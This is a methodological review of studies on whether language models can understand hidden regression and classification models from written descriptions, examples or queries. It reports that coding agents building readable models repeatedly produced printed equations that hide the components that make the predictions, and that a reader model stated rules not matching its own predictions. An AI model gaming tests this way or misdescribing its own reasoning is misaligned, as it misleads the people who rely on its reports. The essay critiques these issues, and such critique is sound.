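Singh and colleagues describe the split as random, but a random split would hardly ever give such even numbers in the last column. They also call the held-out tests new, so they probably wrote those tests separately. A development test and a held-out test with the same name may therefore differ in their data, input values and tolerance.

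### What the pass rates measure

For the types of question described in the previous section, the held-out pass rates vary widely.

| Question | Held-out tests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| At what value of a feature does the output cross a target? | 3 | 81% |
| How much does a one-unit change add, within a tight tolerance? | 3 | 76% |
| In which direction does the output move as a feature increases? | 3 | 56% |
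| How much does the output change when two features change at once? | 3 | 27% |
| How much does a step of several units add? | 3 | 19% |
| Which one feature is inert? | 3 | 7% |

This table doesn't establish that language models can find crossing points but can't recognise an inert feature. Each rate pools 16 standard kinds of regression model with 467 that the coding agent designed, so it mixes texts that contain the answer with texts that don't. Each rate also rests on only three tests (two for some other types of question), and a single badly posed test can lower it by up to a third. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failures in short replies are weak evidence about current models, although the regression models' scores kept roughly the same order when Singh and colleagues tried two newer readers.

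The type of question explains little of the variation in the rest of the results. Several tests in the suite, under different names, ask for the input that produces a stated output. GPT-4o passed 81% of the time on "crossing point", 64% on the inverse problem for linear data and 24% on the inverse problem with an intercept. If the text is a linear formula, an intercept only adds one more number to subtract, which cannot account for the 40-point drop between the two inverse problems.

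Pass rates on questions about changes are just as uneven, at 95% for steps of less than one unit and 19% for steps of several units, although a linear formula calls for the same multiplication in both cases. A fixed tolerance would produce this pattern. If the printed slope is 2.0, the fitted model's true slope at that point is 1.8, and the grader accepts errors of up to 0.5, a reader that uses the printed slope is off by 0.1 for a half-unit step and passes, but is off by 0.8 for a four-unit step and fails. A fixed tolerance can't be the whole explanation, because questions about changes over a wide interval have a pass rate of 62%.

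The question's wording probably matters too. GPT-4o passed 88% of the time when asked for the signed effect of a one-unit change, but only 33% when the question was phrased as a decrease. A reader asked how much the output decreases could reasonably write a fall of 3 as either 3 or −3, so a grader that accepts only one will fail many readers that understood the model.

The question about direction has a different weakness, because it assumes that the model's output moves in only one direction as the input increases. This is true of a linear model, and the reader only has to check the sign of a coefficient. The output of a boosted model fitted to data from a rising formula may dip slightly in places, in which case the correct answer is that it mostly rises.

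The 7% score for naming the inert feature is lower than blind guessing would achieve in a table with ten features. In the development set, by contrast, GPT-4o passed 87% of the time when asked to identify features with a negligible effect. One likely cause of the low score is that a fitted model can use fewer features than the formula behind the data. A decision tree with four end points, for example, uses at most three features. If it is fitted to a table with five, at least two are inert for the tree, even if the formula leaves out only one. If the answer key names just that one, a reader that understands the tree perfectly cannot tell which to choose.

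### Why straight lines score below three-way interactions

On plain prediction, GPT-4o gave the right output 29% of the time when the data came from a linear formula with two to four features but, surprisingly, 93% of the time when the formula multiplied several features together. Difficulty with arithmetic can't explain the low linear score, since GPT-4o was right 90% of the time in another group of tests in which seven to nine features were all active.

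Pass rates for the same kind of test also differ between the development and held-out sets. They rise from 59% in the development set to 92% in the held-out set for quadratic formulas, and from 46% to 89% for formulas with a sine wave. They fall from 63% to 22% for Friedman-1, a standard benchmark formula that combines a sine, a square and two linear terms. The mathematics is almost certainly equally difficult in both sets, so something else about the tests must differ.

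The name of a test describes the formula behind the data, but the reader has to simulate the model fitted to those data. Suppose the formula is x₀ × x₁ × x₂, and the features are independent and centred on zero. A linear regression fitted to these data finds almost no slope in any direction, so it prints something close to a constant, and the reader repeats that constant. If the grader uses the fitted model's output as the correct answer, the reader passes a test of three-way interactions without having to work out an interaction.

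The input values also matter. If all three features are 0.5, their product is 0.125, so a reader that ignores the interaction is off by only 0.125. If all three are 2, the error is 8. A tolerance of 0.5 would accept the first answer but not the second. A linear formula with large coefficients, tested at large inputs with a tight tolerance, could easily be a harder test than a formula with an interaction.

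The answer key comes from the fitted model in some tests and from the formula that generated the data in others. If the formula gives 6 for some row and a small tree fitted to the data returns 4.9, a reader that follows the tree correctly will answer 4.9, which may be marked wrong if the key comes from the formula.

Singh and colleagues do not print the tolerances or the input values, and we can't tell from the pass rates alone how much each of these causes contributes. But one of the evolved models is good evidence that many of the failures come from the tests. TinyDTDepth2 is a decision tree with only four leaves. To predict any row, the reader checks two conditions and copies a number, with no arithmetic. Its score on the held-out tests is still only 0.71. GPT-4o may have misread the tree in some cases, but it is hard to believe that it did so in 29% of the tests. More likely, even a complete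 and very simple description is not enough for a perfect score in this suite, so 0.71 does not mean that GPT-4o understood 71% of the tree.

### What different models can print

These problems matter less for comparing hidden models, because every kind of model faces the same 157 tests. The differences between them are large.

| Hidden model | What it can print | Share of held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
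| Ordinary linear regression | A formula | 0.69 |
| Small decision tree (8 end points) | All its branches | 0.66 |
| Explainable boosting machine | A curve for each feature | 0.49 |
| TabPFN | No formula or branches | 0.17 |

The more readable models were generally less accurate. Singh and colleagues ranked all the models by their prediction errors on 65 tables and scaled the average ranks from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN scored 0.16, while the most readable standard models scored between 0.60 and 0.82.

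The explainable boosting machine scored low in the newer suite, although GPT-4 had succeeded with the same kind of model. GPT-4 saw one curve at a time and answered questions about that curve, whereas the reader in the newer suite has to find the right entry in each of several long lists and add these entries up. Singh and colleagues note that the texts of the explainable boosting machine and two similar models grow with the data, and that these models do badly on the held-out tests even though they predict well.

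Experiments with computer programs also suggest that language models make more mistakes when they have to follow more steps. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested 14 models on predicting the output of short programs. Accuracy mostly fell as the program had to make more decisions before producing its output, which is much like following a longer branch of a decision tree. The effect was modest, with a correlation of −0.17 for the median model. The correlation was positive for Gemini 3 Pro, at 0.27, so long texts may be less of an obstacle for stronger models.

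Printing a tree's branches seems to give a reader information that examples of its behavior don't. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) had language models describe the differences between two classifiers fitted to the same table. A second language model received the description and one classifier's outputs, and had to predict the other's outputs. For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of rows, the second model was up to 80% accurate when the description was based on examples alone. This is about what it would have scored by copying the outputs it was given (75% to 80%). Accuracy rose to 90% when the describing model also saw the trees' structure.

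TabPFN has nothing comparable to print, and the usual substitute, a list of feature importances, leaves most questions open. Consider two models of features that vary independently from 0 to 5:

A: 2x₁ + x₂

B: 10 − 2x₁ + x₂

If importance is measured as the share of the variance in the output, the list would be "x₁: 80%, x₂: 20%" for both models. But when x₁ increases by one unit, A's output rises by 2 and B's falls by 2, and when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, A returns 2 and B returns 8. No reader could tell from the list which model it describes. The list shows which feature matters more, but not what the model predicts, in which direction a feature pushes the output, or where the output crosses a target.

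So a careful reader should score near zero on those questions. Questions about which features matter are in the feature attribution category, which makes up 26 of the 157 held-out tests, or 17%. TabPFN's score is also 17%, though the match is partly a coincidence. Some tests in that category require the size and sign of an effect, which feature importances don't provide, and GPT-4o sometimes guessed the answers to questions in other categories.

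A description of a black-box model could include more than feature importances. Lengerich and colleagues suggested giving a language model curves computed from Shapley values, which look like the curves of an additive model. They also pointed out that these curves only approximate a neural network or a large ensemble, whereas an additive model's own curves describe it exactly. A reader could therefore interpret the description perfectly and still give wrong answers about the black box.

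### Descriptions designed for a language model

Singh and colleagues wanted models that are both accurate and readable. They had coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, rewrite a single Python file containing the code that makes predictions and prints the description. After each change, the agent measured the model's accuracy on the 65 tables, ran the 43 development tests, recorded the results and tried a new idea. The most readable model they highlight passes 80% of the held-out tests, compared with 69% for ordinary linear regression.

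Part of the gain comes from strict limits on length. The agents capped the depth of a tree, the number of features or the number of bends in a curve, so that the text stayed short however much data the model was trained on. They also worked on the presentation separately from the prediction. Older work had already shown that presentation matters. In quick experiments by Lengerich and colleagues, GPT-4 described a curve somewhat differently when they shifted it upwards to make all its values positive, even though its shape stayed the same.

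Two of the evolved models show what this can mean in practice. Singh and colleagues fitted both to data from the formula

y = 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ + g(x₂) + noise

where g has a slope of 1.5 when x₂ is positive and 0.3 when it is negative. A fourth feature, x₃, has no effect.

The first model, SmartAdditive, is an additive model that checks how close each of its curves is to a straight line. If a line fits well enough (an R² above 0.90) and the feature matters enough, the model prints a single coefficient. Otherwise it prints the curve as a table. For these data it prints

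y = 1.8974x₀ + 0.3974x₁ + 0.5368

and a table of corrections for x₂, which range from −0.9201 for values up to −1.3747 to +2.8050 for values above 2.2444.

The second, HingeEBM, has two parts. One is a set of lines with bends in them. The other is an explainable boosting machine that corrects the errors of the first part, if there is enough left to correct, and never appears in the text. The bends don't appear either, because the printing code merges them into one slope per feature:

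y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

For the row x₀ = 1, x₁ = 0, x₂ = −2, the formula behind the data gives 1.4. A reader that follows SmartAdditive's text gets 1.51, while one that follows HingeEBM's text gets −1.22. HingeEBM itself presumably returns something much nearer to 1.4, since its hidden part is meant to correct such errors. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the printed equation is exact only above the highest bend. The slope of 1.54, which they describe as an approximate average effect of x₂, is close to the slope for positive values. If x₂ is negative as often as positive, the average slope is about 0.9.

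The heading of the text makes matters worse, because both models print "Ridge Regression" above their equations although neither is a ridge regression. A reader that believes the heading will conclude from HingeEBM's text that an extra unit of x₂ always has the same effect, which is false for these data.

Despite this, HingeEBM passes 71% of the held-out tests, against 73% for SmartAdditive, and it is far more accurate, with an average rank of 0.19 compared with 0.62. A simplified equation can evidently do well in these tests if it is close enough to the model at the inputs the examiner happens to use. The agents found the same trick more than once. RidgeRFResid prints only a linear equation but adds 0.6 times the output of a hidden random forest to its predictions, and it passes 67% of the tests.

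Singh and colleagues say that TeacherStudentRuleSpline, the model that scored 80%, uses boosted trees for its "batch path" and a short formula, fitted to imitate those trees, for its written description. They don't explain which of the two produces the answer when the grader sends a single row. If the formula does, then the 80% measures how well a language model reads the formula, while the accuracy on the 65 tables is that of the boosted trees.

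In all these cases the printed equation is a surrogate for the hidden model, and its reliability depends on how closely its outputs match the model's. This can be measured without a language model, by evaluating the equation on many rows and comparing the results with the hidden model's predictions. Singh and colleagues do not report this comparison, so we cannot tell from their scores whether a reader misread a faithful equation or correctly used an unfaithful one.

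## Answering from a fixed set of inputs and outputs

A reader that gets only examples has to infer the rule that a written description would have stated. For example, a reader might see three rows from the hidden model f in the section on questions, all with x₂ = 0. The output is 10 at x₁ = 0, 10 at x₁ = 1 and 16 at x₁ = 4. At least four simple rules fit these rows exactly, and they give different answers to almost every question.

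| Rule | Output at x₁ = 5 | Effect of moving x₁ from 4 to 5 | Does the output ever fall as x₁ rises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat up to 2, then rising by 3 per unit (f itself) | 19 | +3 | No |
| Straight lines through neighbouring examples | 18 | +2 | No |
| The parabola 10 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₁² | 20 | +4 | Yes, between 0 and 0.5 |
| The output of the nearest example | 16 | 0 | No |

A reader with query access could rule out the other three with one query at x₁ = 5. A reader with fixed examples has to choose a rule by assuming something about what models are usually like, then do the arithmetic within its reply unless it has a calculator. A wrong answer can therefore come from too few examples, a poor choice of rule or an arithmetic error.

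### Ranking features from very few examples

Early tests asked for a ranking of features rather than an output. In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 sixteen slightly altered copies of a row, with the class that a black-box model assigned to each, and asked which features mattered most. For logistic regressions, they compared the answer with the coefficients. For neural networks, they altered the features GPT-4 had named and measured how much the predicted probability changed. GPT-4 did about as well as LIME, a standard method that fits a linear model around one row, when LIME also had only sixteen copies. In *On Evaluating LLMs’ Capabilities as Functional Approximators*, Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested separately how well models find patterns in numbers and how well they use background knowledge. For the first test, they removed all names from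 the data and rescaled the values to between 0 and 1. For the second, they put the names back and told the model to use what it knew about the field. GPT-4 was relatively weak at finding patterns and strong at using background knowledge, so it may score well on familiar features without learning much from the examples.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied individual predictions. They fitted a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model to 39,239 consumer loans with 24 features. For each borrower they ranked the features by their contribution to the predicted risk of default, using coefficient times value for the regression and Shapley values for the trees. They then gave three language models two tasks on 500 borrowers.

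In the copying task, the prompt contained the correct ranking and an instruction to reproduce it. The readers made one mistake in 3,000 replies, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in the name of a feature. In the other task, the prompt contained one borrower's features and the predicted probability, and the reader had to name the four features that contributed most to that prediction. Some prompts also included two other borrowers with the correct answers. The table gives the average share of the four correct features that each reader named.

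| Reader | Regression, no solved cases | Regression, two solved cases | Boosted trees, no solved cases | Boosted trees, two solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would score 0.17 on average, so without solved cases the readers did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. No reader could have done well except by luck, because a single row with a single output is compatible with any ranking of the features. A reader can at most say what usually matters in lending.

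The improvement with two solved cases is also hard to interpret. Geng and colleagues suggest that the regression's contributions follow a more regular pattern across borrowers. If so, a reader could improve just by repeating features from the solved cases, and the study has no baseline that does this. The features also include the lowest and highest credit scores, which differ by exactly four points for every borrower shown in the prompts. A fitted model divides the weight between two such columns almost arbitrarily, but a reader that names the wrong one loses marks.

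Geng and colleagues conclude that lenders should use language models to put computed rankings into words, not to replace the computation. That advice is sensible when the language model sees one borrower, but the experiment can't show what it would infer from an adequate set of examples.

### Predictions and stated rules

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, supplied many more examples. They mainly tested Claude Opus 4.6, which had to answer in a single reply without tools. The tasks were classification rather than regression, and the labels came from real data or known formulas rather than a fitted model, but the language model still had to label new rows after seeing labelled ones.

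Garnelo and Czarnecki built twenty tasks with only two features, so each could be drawn as a map. The labels formed patterns such as checkerboards, rings, spirals and interlocking crescents. The language model saw 60 labelled points and had to label a grid of 400 others. They then compared its labels with those from 252 versions of standard classifiers. The closest match was a Gaussian process, which relies mostly on nearby examples and agreed with the language model on 91.6% of the grid. Copying the label of the nearest example gave 91.0% agreement. Distance-based methods were also the closest matches to a second language model, Qwen3-235B. Similar outputs don't prove a similar computation, but we would expect these outputs from a model that compares each point with its neighbours and has no general rule.

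In a separate experiment they asked the reader to state its rule as well.

1. A program generates 200 points for a task and gives the reader 160 with their labels and 40 without.
2. The reader returns labels for the 40 points, an explanation in words and the same rule as a short line of code. A line such as x0**2 + x1**2 < 0.5, for example, describes a circle.
3. The program runs this code across the whole map and draws the boundary between the areas where it gives different labels.
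4. Garnelo and Czarnecki compare the boundary and the 40 predictions with the true pattern.

The reader's predictions and stated rule both matched the pattern in 6 of the 20 tasks. In 4 tasks the predictions largely matched but the rule did not, and in the other 10 neither matched.

Only the 4 tasks in the middle group clearly show a gap between the reader's predictions and what it said. A reader that stated a wrong rule and followed it would be among the 10 failures, as would a reader that ignored its own rule. Running the code on the 40 points and counting how often it agreed with the reader's labels would easily have distinguished the two cases, but Garnelo and Czarnecki used the code only to draw the boundary. They also judged the matches by eye, from one reply per task.

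The required format may explain part of the gap, because a spiral is awkward to write as a short line of code, and labels copied from nearby examples may not follow any short rule. The reader may have labelled the points first and then made up a rule that sounded suitable. Even so, an examiner who accepted the stated rule as an account of how the reader made its predictions would have been misled in those 4 tasks.

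### Too many columns

With two features, the reader could at least predict reasonably well in half of the tasks. Real tables have more features, and Garnelo and Czarnecki found that the reader failed because of the number of columns.

Datasets that the language model had memorized had to be excluded first. To find them, every row of one class was removed from each dataset's examples, and the language model was then asked to label those rows. A method that learns only from the prompt can't give the right label, because that label never appears in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right label almost every time for two famous datasets, one on irises and one on breast cancer.

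On the 11 datasets that remained after this and other checks, the reader scored about 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always giving the most common label and 1 means matching the best standard method. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer labels per reply made a difference, and moving the classes further apart helped only slightly. The reader could also locate information in a wide table. When the correct label was hidden in one of up to 60 columns, it usually found the column and copied the label.

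To vary the number of columns, they replaced the features with random weighted sums of them. The eight standard methods stayed level or improved as the number of columns grew. The reader got worse, and from about 16 columns it did no better on most datasets than always giving the most common label. The same happened when they spread the two-feature tasks over as many as 64 columns, even though almost any two of those columns were enough to recover the original features.

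These results come from one main model working without tools. A reader able to run code could apply one of the standard methods in a few lines, and all of those methods coped with the extra columns. If the reader has no tools, a test that shows it examples with a dozen or more features may mainly measure its difficulty with extra columns, whatever the questions are about.

### Asking for values separately or together

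Garnelo and Czarnecki asked for many labels in each reply. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, show that this choice can change the answers. They gave language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, a few points on a curve and asked for its height at other places, either in a separate prompt for each place or in one prompt for the whole list. In the single prompt, the model produces each number from text that includes its earlier answers, which separate prompts leave out. The models had to answer without showing any working.

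In the main comparison, Lei and Cooper gave the language model two points and told it that the curve was bell-shaped or S-shaped, which leaves infinitely many possible curves. They repeated every request 50 times. GPT-4o's separate answers still formed smooth curves, although nothing in the procedure made them consistent. For bell shapes, its answers rarely rose above about 1 and often put the peak between the two points, although both points could just as well have been on the same side of the peak. GPT-4o was evidently using its own assumptions to choose among the possible curves.

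When the readers gave their answers as a list, the curves were more coherent but agreed with the two given points less often. To measure that agreement, Lei and Cooper checked whether any curve of the stated shape could pass through the two points and the predicted one. Suppose a bell curve has height 0.5 at x = −1 and at x = 1. At x = 0 it can have any height above 0.5, so an answer of 0.8 passes and 0.4 fails.

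This check looks at one answer at a time. An answer of 0.29 at x = 2 would also pass, because a bell curve with a peak of 0.6 has that height there. But the curve with a peak of 0.8 has fallen to 0.12 at x = 2, so no single curve gives both 0.8 and 0.29. Asking each question separately can therefore produce answers that are each possible on their own but don't describe any one function. Asking them together gives a more coherent function, though it may fit the examples less well.

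Naming the correct type of curve in the prompt improved the predictions, and naming a wrong type made them worse. A warning that many functions fit the points made the separate answers more varied, especially where the points constrained the function least, but it had much less effect on lists. As a control, Lei and Cooper tried an irrelevant warning about the colour and smell of food, which changed little.

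When Lei and Cooper revealed twenty points one at a time, the language models' final predictions also depended on the order of the points, while a Gaussian process's did not. Two tests with the same examples and questions could therefore give different results for the same language model if the examples were in a different order.

Lei and Cooper also asked readers to choose a label for the shape of the curve. In some trials the reader gave steadily rising numbers but chose the label "unclear", and in one it chose "linear_decreasing" although the visible trend was upwards. Garnelo and Czarnecki found the same kind of mismatch, but Lei and Cooper show selected cases and don't report how often it occurred.

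Another experiment suggests that a language model can do well largely because it recognises the function. Lei and Cooper used GPT-4o's predictions to search for the best input to the Branin function, a standard test problem for optimisation software, which the prompt described only as unknown. With separate prompts, GPT-4o did better than a Gaussian process, but this advantage disappeared when they moved the function's best points to unfamiliar places.

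### Ten examples and a vote of decision trees

None of this shows how well a perfect reader would have done with the same examples. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison, with 720 small language models as the hidden models. Each was fine-tuned to answer yes or no according to a randomly drawn decision tree. The input is a row of ten named fields, such as the details of a car someone might buy. A tree of depth 1 tests one field, and a tree of depth 4 tests four.

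The reader, GPT-5.1, sees ten random rows with the hidden model's answers and writes a rule in words. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to the other 90 rows. Predictions better than the stated rule, which occurred in four of Garnelo and Czarnecki's tasks, are therefore almost impossible here. Zhong and colleagues compare the results with those of two simple programs given the same ten rows. One searches for decision trees that fit all ten answers and combines their votes on each new row. The other copies the answer of the most similar row.

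| Depth of the tree | Rule written by GPT-5.1 | Vote of trees | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 97.3% | 72.8% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 86.6% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 58.2% | 59.0% |

These figures are for hidden models that were not trained to explain themselves. GPT-5.1 falls from 94% to 57%, which is not much better than a coin toss. The vote falls slightly further, from 97% to 58%, even though it has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a tree, so most of the decline must come from the shortage of examples.

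A rough count shows why. Suppose every field splits the rows in half at a known place, and the hidden model outputs yes for between 40% and 60% of rows, as Zhong and colleagues required of their trees. There are 20 possible rules that use one field, 110 that use up to two, about 7,000 that use up to three and about 7.5 million that use up to four. A typical wrong rule has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten random answers. If rules can use at most two fields, the right rule will usually be the only one that fits all ten. With up to three fields, about seven wrong rules will also fit, and with up to four, more than 7,000 will. The real trees can also split numeric fields at different places, which adds more candidates.

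GPT-5.1 was further behind the vote in naming the right fields. Zhong and colleagues score this with F1, which reaches 100% only if the rule names every field in the tree and no others. At depth 3, GPT-5.1 scored 44.5% and the vote 57.8%. Their predictions were almost equally accurate, so comparing only predictions would have missed most of this difference.

Some of the hidden models had also learned to give reasons for their answers. When the reasons were true, showing them to GPT-5.1 raised its average accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. When they cited fields that the tree didn't use, accuracy was 73.1% with them and 75.0% without. The ten examples apparently limited the harm from false reasons but didn't eliminate it.

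### Finding planted patterns with a calculator

A reader with a large table and a calculator has plenty of examples and doesn't need to do the arithmetic itself. Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) tested readers under these conditions in *SLEUTHBENCH*, though their questions are about data, not a hidden model. They take a public table of 1,000 rows, such as house sales or bicycle rentals, change it so that it contains a known pattern, and ask the reader to find the pattern using Python.

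Several of the patterns correspond to questions about hidden models. One reverses a trend by adding a V-shaped effect to a feature that previously moved the outcome in one direction. Another creates a plateau by adding an effect that grows up to some value of a feature and then levels off. The question doesn't name the feature. For a plateau, the reader has to give the feature and the value where the effect levels off.

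A separate program checks that each pattern is visible in the changed table. For example, if the outcome should peak in the middle of a feature's range, the program divides the rows into five equal groups. It checks that the average outcome rises and then falls, and that the highest average is in the group where the peak should be. Another program calculates the correct value by fitting two smooth curves to the changed table and averaging the positions of their peaks.

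Six language models answered 64 such questions about feature effects, first with Python alone and then with an extra tool. This tool provided summary statistics for the table, along with the curves and interactions of an explainable boosting machine fitted to it.

| Reader | Python alone | With the fitted model and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.8% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 65.6% |
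| Claude Fable 5 | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| All six | 41.9% | 68.0% |

All of these readers can write the code to fit an additive model, so the low scores with Python alone probably reflect a poor choice of analysis. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna had to find the two features with the strongest joint effect on road traffic. Using Python alone, it compared several measures of interaction and wrongly chose month and weather description. Those two columns have 336 possible combinations for only 1,000 rows, and some measures come out high by chance when the groups are that small. With the extra tool, it compared the fitted model's interactions and correctly chose month and temperature.

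The results by question wording support the same conclusion. With Python alone, the readers got 51.0% right when a question used statistical terms such as "inverted-U relationship", but 32.8% when it described the same pattern in business language, such as a "sweet spot". With the extra tool, the scores were 70.8% and 65.1%. Because the tool supplied general statistics as well as the fitted model, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model's curves.

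For questions that ask for a value, Jia and colleagues accept errors of up to 5% of the correct value, which makes the grading uneven. An answer could miss a construction year of 1970 by 98 years and still pass, while one that missed a temperature of 0.2 degrees by more than 0.01 degrees would fail.

The answer key always comes from the changed table, and the additive model is only a tool for the reader. The same patterns should be easier to find in a hidden model's outputs, which lack the noise in real outcomes, unless fitting the model has smoothed the patterns away.

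## Choosing which inputs to query

A reader with query access sends a row, sees the output, revises its guess about the hidden model and uses the new guess to pick the next row. The most useful rows are often those for which the guess makes a definite prediction that could be wrong. The table shows eight queries to the hidden model from the section on questions, f(x) = 10 + 3 × max(0, x₁ − 2) + 2 × x₂ × x₃. The reader knows only that there are four features and what their ranges are.

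| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Prediction | Output | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, 2 | None | 8 | None |
| 4, 1, −1, 2 | None | 14 | x₁ adds 2 per unit |
| 2.5, 1, −1, 2 | 11 | 9.5 | x₁ adds nothing up to 2 and then 3 per unit, or its effect is a parabola |
| 2, 1, −1, 2 | 8 if flat up to 2, 8.67 if a parabola | 8 | x₁ adds nothing up to 2 and then 3 per unit |
| 1, 3, −1, 2 | None | 4 | x₂ subtracts 2 per unit |
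| 1, 1, +1, 2 | None | 12 | Switching x₃ adds 4 |
| 1, 3, +1, 2 | 8 | 16 | x₂ and x₃ interact |
| 1, 1, −1, 5 | None | 8 | x₄ has no effect in this row |

After three queries, two guesses about x₁ fit all the outputs. The reader queries x₁ = 2 next because the two guesses give different outputs there. A reader with fixed examples could choose between the guesses only if the examples happened to include such a row.

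### What each strategy misses

Most of these queries change only one feature. This suits questions about sensitivity, because any change in the output must come from that feature. But the result holds only for the starting row. If the reader had stopped after six queries, it would have inferred that x₂ always lowers the output.

Some effects never appear when features are changed one at a time. Suppose a tree adds 5 to the output only when x₁ and x₂ are both above 4. If both are 1 in the starting row, changing either one alone will not alter the output, so both will seem to have no effect. The reader can guard against this by repeating the process from several very different rows. *Failing to Explore* (2026) similarly proposes that language models searching for the maximum of a hidden function divide their limited queries among independent searches and keep the best result.

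Repeatedly halving an interval works well for finding where the output crosses a target value, but the output must start below the target at one end and above it at the other. If the output is 10 at both ends and rises to 14 in the middle, it crosses 12 twice, and querying only the end points would miss both crossings. A few evenly spaced queries before the halving would probably reveal the rise.

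The seventh query tests one pair of features for an interaction, but ten features form 45 pairs, and 24 features form 276. Starting by changing every feature at once takes fewer queries. For f, going from the first row of the table to (4, 3, +1, 5) gives 22, but the separate effects predict only 14, so there must be an interaction somewhere. The reader can then split the features into smaller groups to find it. This method fails if two interactions cancel each other out.

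### Whether language models isolate one variable

Older language models usually didn't change one variable at a time unless told to. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models, including GPT-4o, on 174 hidden equations with three to five variables, such as A + B/C. The models could set the variables and see the result, but had no calculator. The researchers labelled a sample of runs by three open models. Without guidance or worked examples, 21.6% of the queries changed exactly one variable, and the others changed several or repeated an earlier row. With guidance at each step, the share that changed exactly one variable rose to 91.6%.

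Guidance also helped most readers find the exact equation. Llama 3.3 70B found it 12.6% of the time without guidance and 24.7% with it. But the guided readers also got feedback from a program on whether their equations were correct, so the gain can't be attributed to better queries alone.

In another condition, which comes closer to isolating the effect of query choice, Knežević and colleagues varied one variable at a time themselves and gave the readers the results. Five of the seven readers solved more equations than when they chose their own rows, and one solved the same number. GPT-4o solved 29 instead of 38, but that drop could be chance. Without worked examples, the best score in this condition was still only 16.7%, so the readers' main difficulty was turning the results into an equation.

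Like a regression model, these equations take numbers and return a number, and their variables interact through multiplication and division. But they are exact and short, and every variable affects the output.

### The same data, chosen or received

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, compared a reader's own queries with examples that it merely received. (This is not the loan study in the previous section, whose first author is also called Geng.) They used three kinds of black box:

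- **Programs.** Each of 100 short programs transforms a list of numbers, for example by returning its third element.
- **Formal languages.** Each of 46 rules determines which strings are allowed. One rule allows any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The reader can ask whether the rule allows a particular string.
- **Equations.** A formula from economics gives the value of a basket of goods as U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r), where xᵢ is the quantity of good i. The reader submits two baskets and learns only which has the higher value. It has to work out the weights aᵢ and the exponent r.

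The main reader was GPT-4o. In the passive condition, it received between 2 and 100 random examples. In the active condition, it started with ten and then had up to 50 rounds. In each round it could query an input, test a predicted output or stop. Another version of GPT-4o scored its descriptions of the programs and languages. For the equations, the score depended on the error in the weights and exponent.

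Geng and colleagues used Bayesian programs as a benchmark. These start with a range of possible rules and update the probability of each as examples come in. With few examples, GPT-4o did better than the benchmark on the program and language tasks, but it stopped improving at about ten examples, while the benchmark continued to improve. The researchers had given the benchmark a considerable advantage by making sure the true rule was among its possible rules.

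GPT-4o did better on all three kinds of black box when it chose the queries. To test whether this was because it picked more informative inputs, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same queries and answers as passive data. It scored lower than when it had chosen them itself. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well with GPT-4o's queries as with random examples, or slightly better, but it did best with its own. The Bayesian programs did not consistently benefit from GPT-4o's queries either.

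They conclude that choosing queries helps partly because it lets a reader test its own beliefs. This is plausible, but the passive reader also lacked the analysis that GPT-4o had written between queries. Without any reasoning between queries, GPT-4o scored 43.4 on programs and 24.1 on languages. Letting it analyse the data freely after every five queries raised those scores to 50.8 and 34.7. A fairer control would show the passive reader the same examples in batches and let it write an analysis after each batch.

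### Overcomplication and overlooking

Two people examined 20 very poor passive answers for each kind of black box. They called an answer *overcomplicated* if its rule was more elaborate than necessary, and *overlooking* if it made too little use of the data. For programs, 17 of the 20 answers were overcomplicated, while for equations, 16 of the 20 were overlooking. For languages, 8 were overcomplicated, 11 were overlooking, and one fitted neither category.

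In one case labelled overcomplicated, the program returned the third element of a list, but GPT-4o answered that it sorted the list first. The first example rules this out, because the list was 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 and the output was 5, whereas the third element after sorting is 51. GPT-4o therefore overlooked the data here too, so the two labels overlap more than the counts suggest.

In an equation with four goods, the correct weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with an exponent of 0.4. GPT-4o described a sensible procedure for fitting them, then answered 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with an exponent of 0.5. It probably never carried out the procedure, because its formula picks the wrong basket in the first example, which one line of code would have shown.

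As complexity increased, choosing queries helped less with programs and more with equations. It didn't help at all in an additional test with board games, where the reader had to set up a board and choose a move for each query. Geng and colleagues think this made it too hard to probe unusual cases.

Only the equations resemble a regression model, and even there the language model is told only which of two outputs is larger, not the outputs themselves. It could find that more of a good raises the value, but not by how much. The language models tested are also old. The others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, all released by early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, the only one trained to reason at length, kept learning from more passive examples, though it was not significantly better overall.

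### Replaying a system's queries

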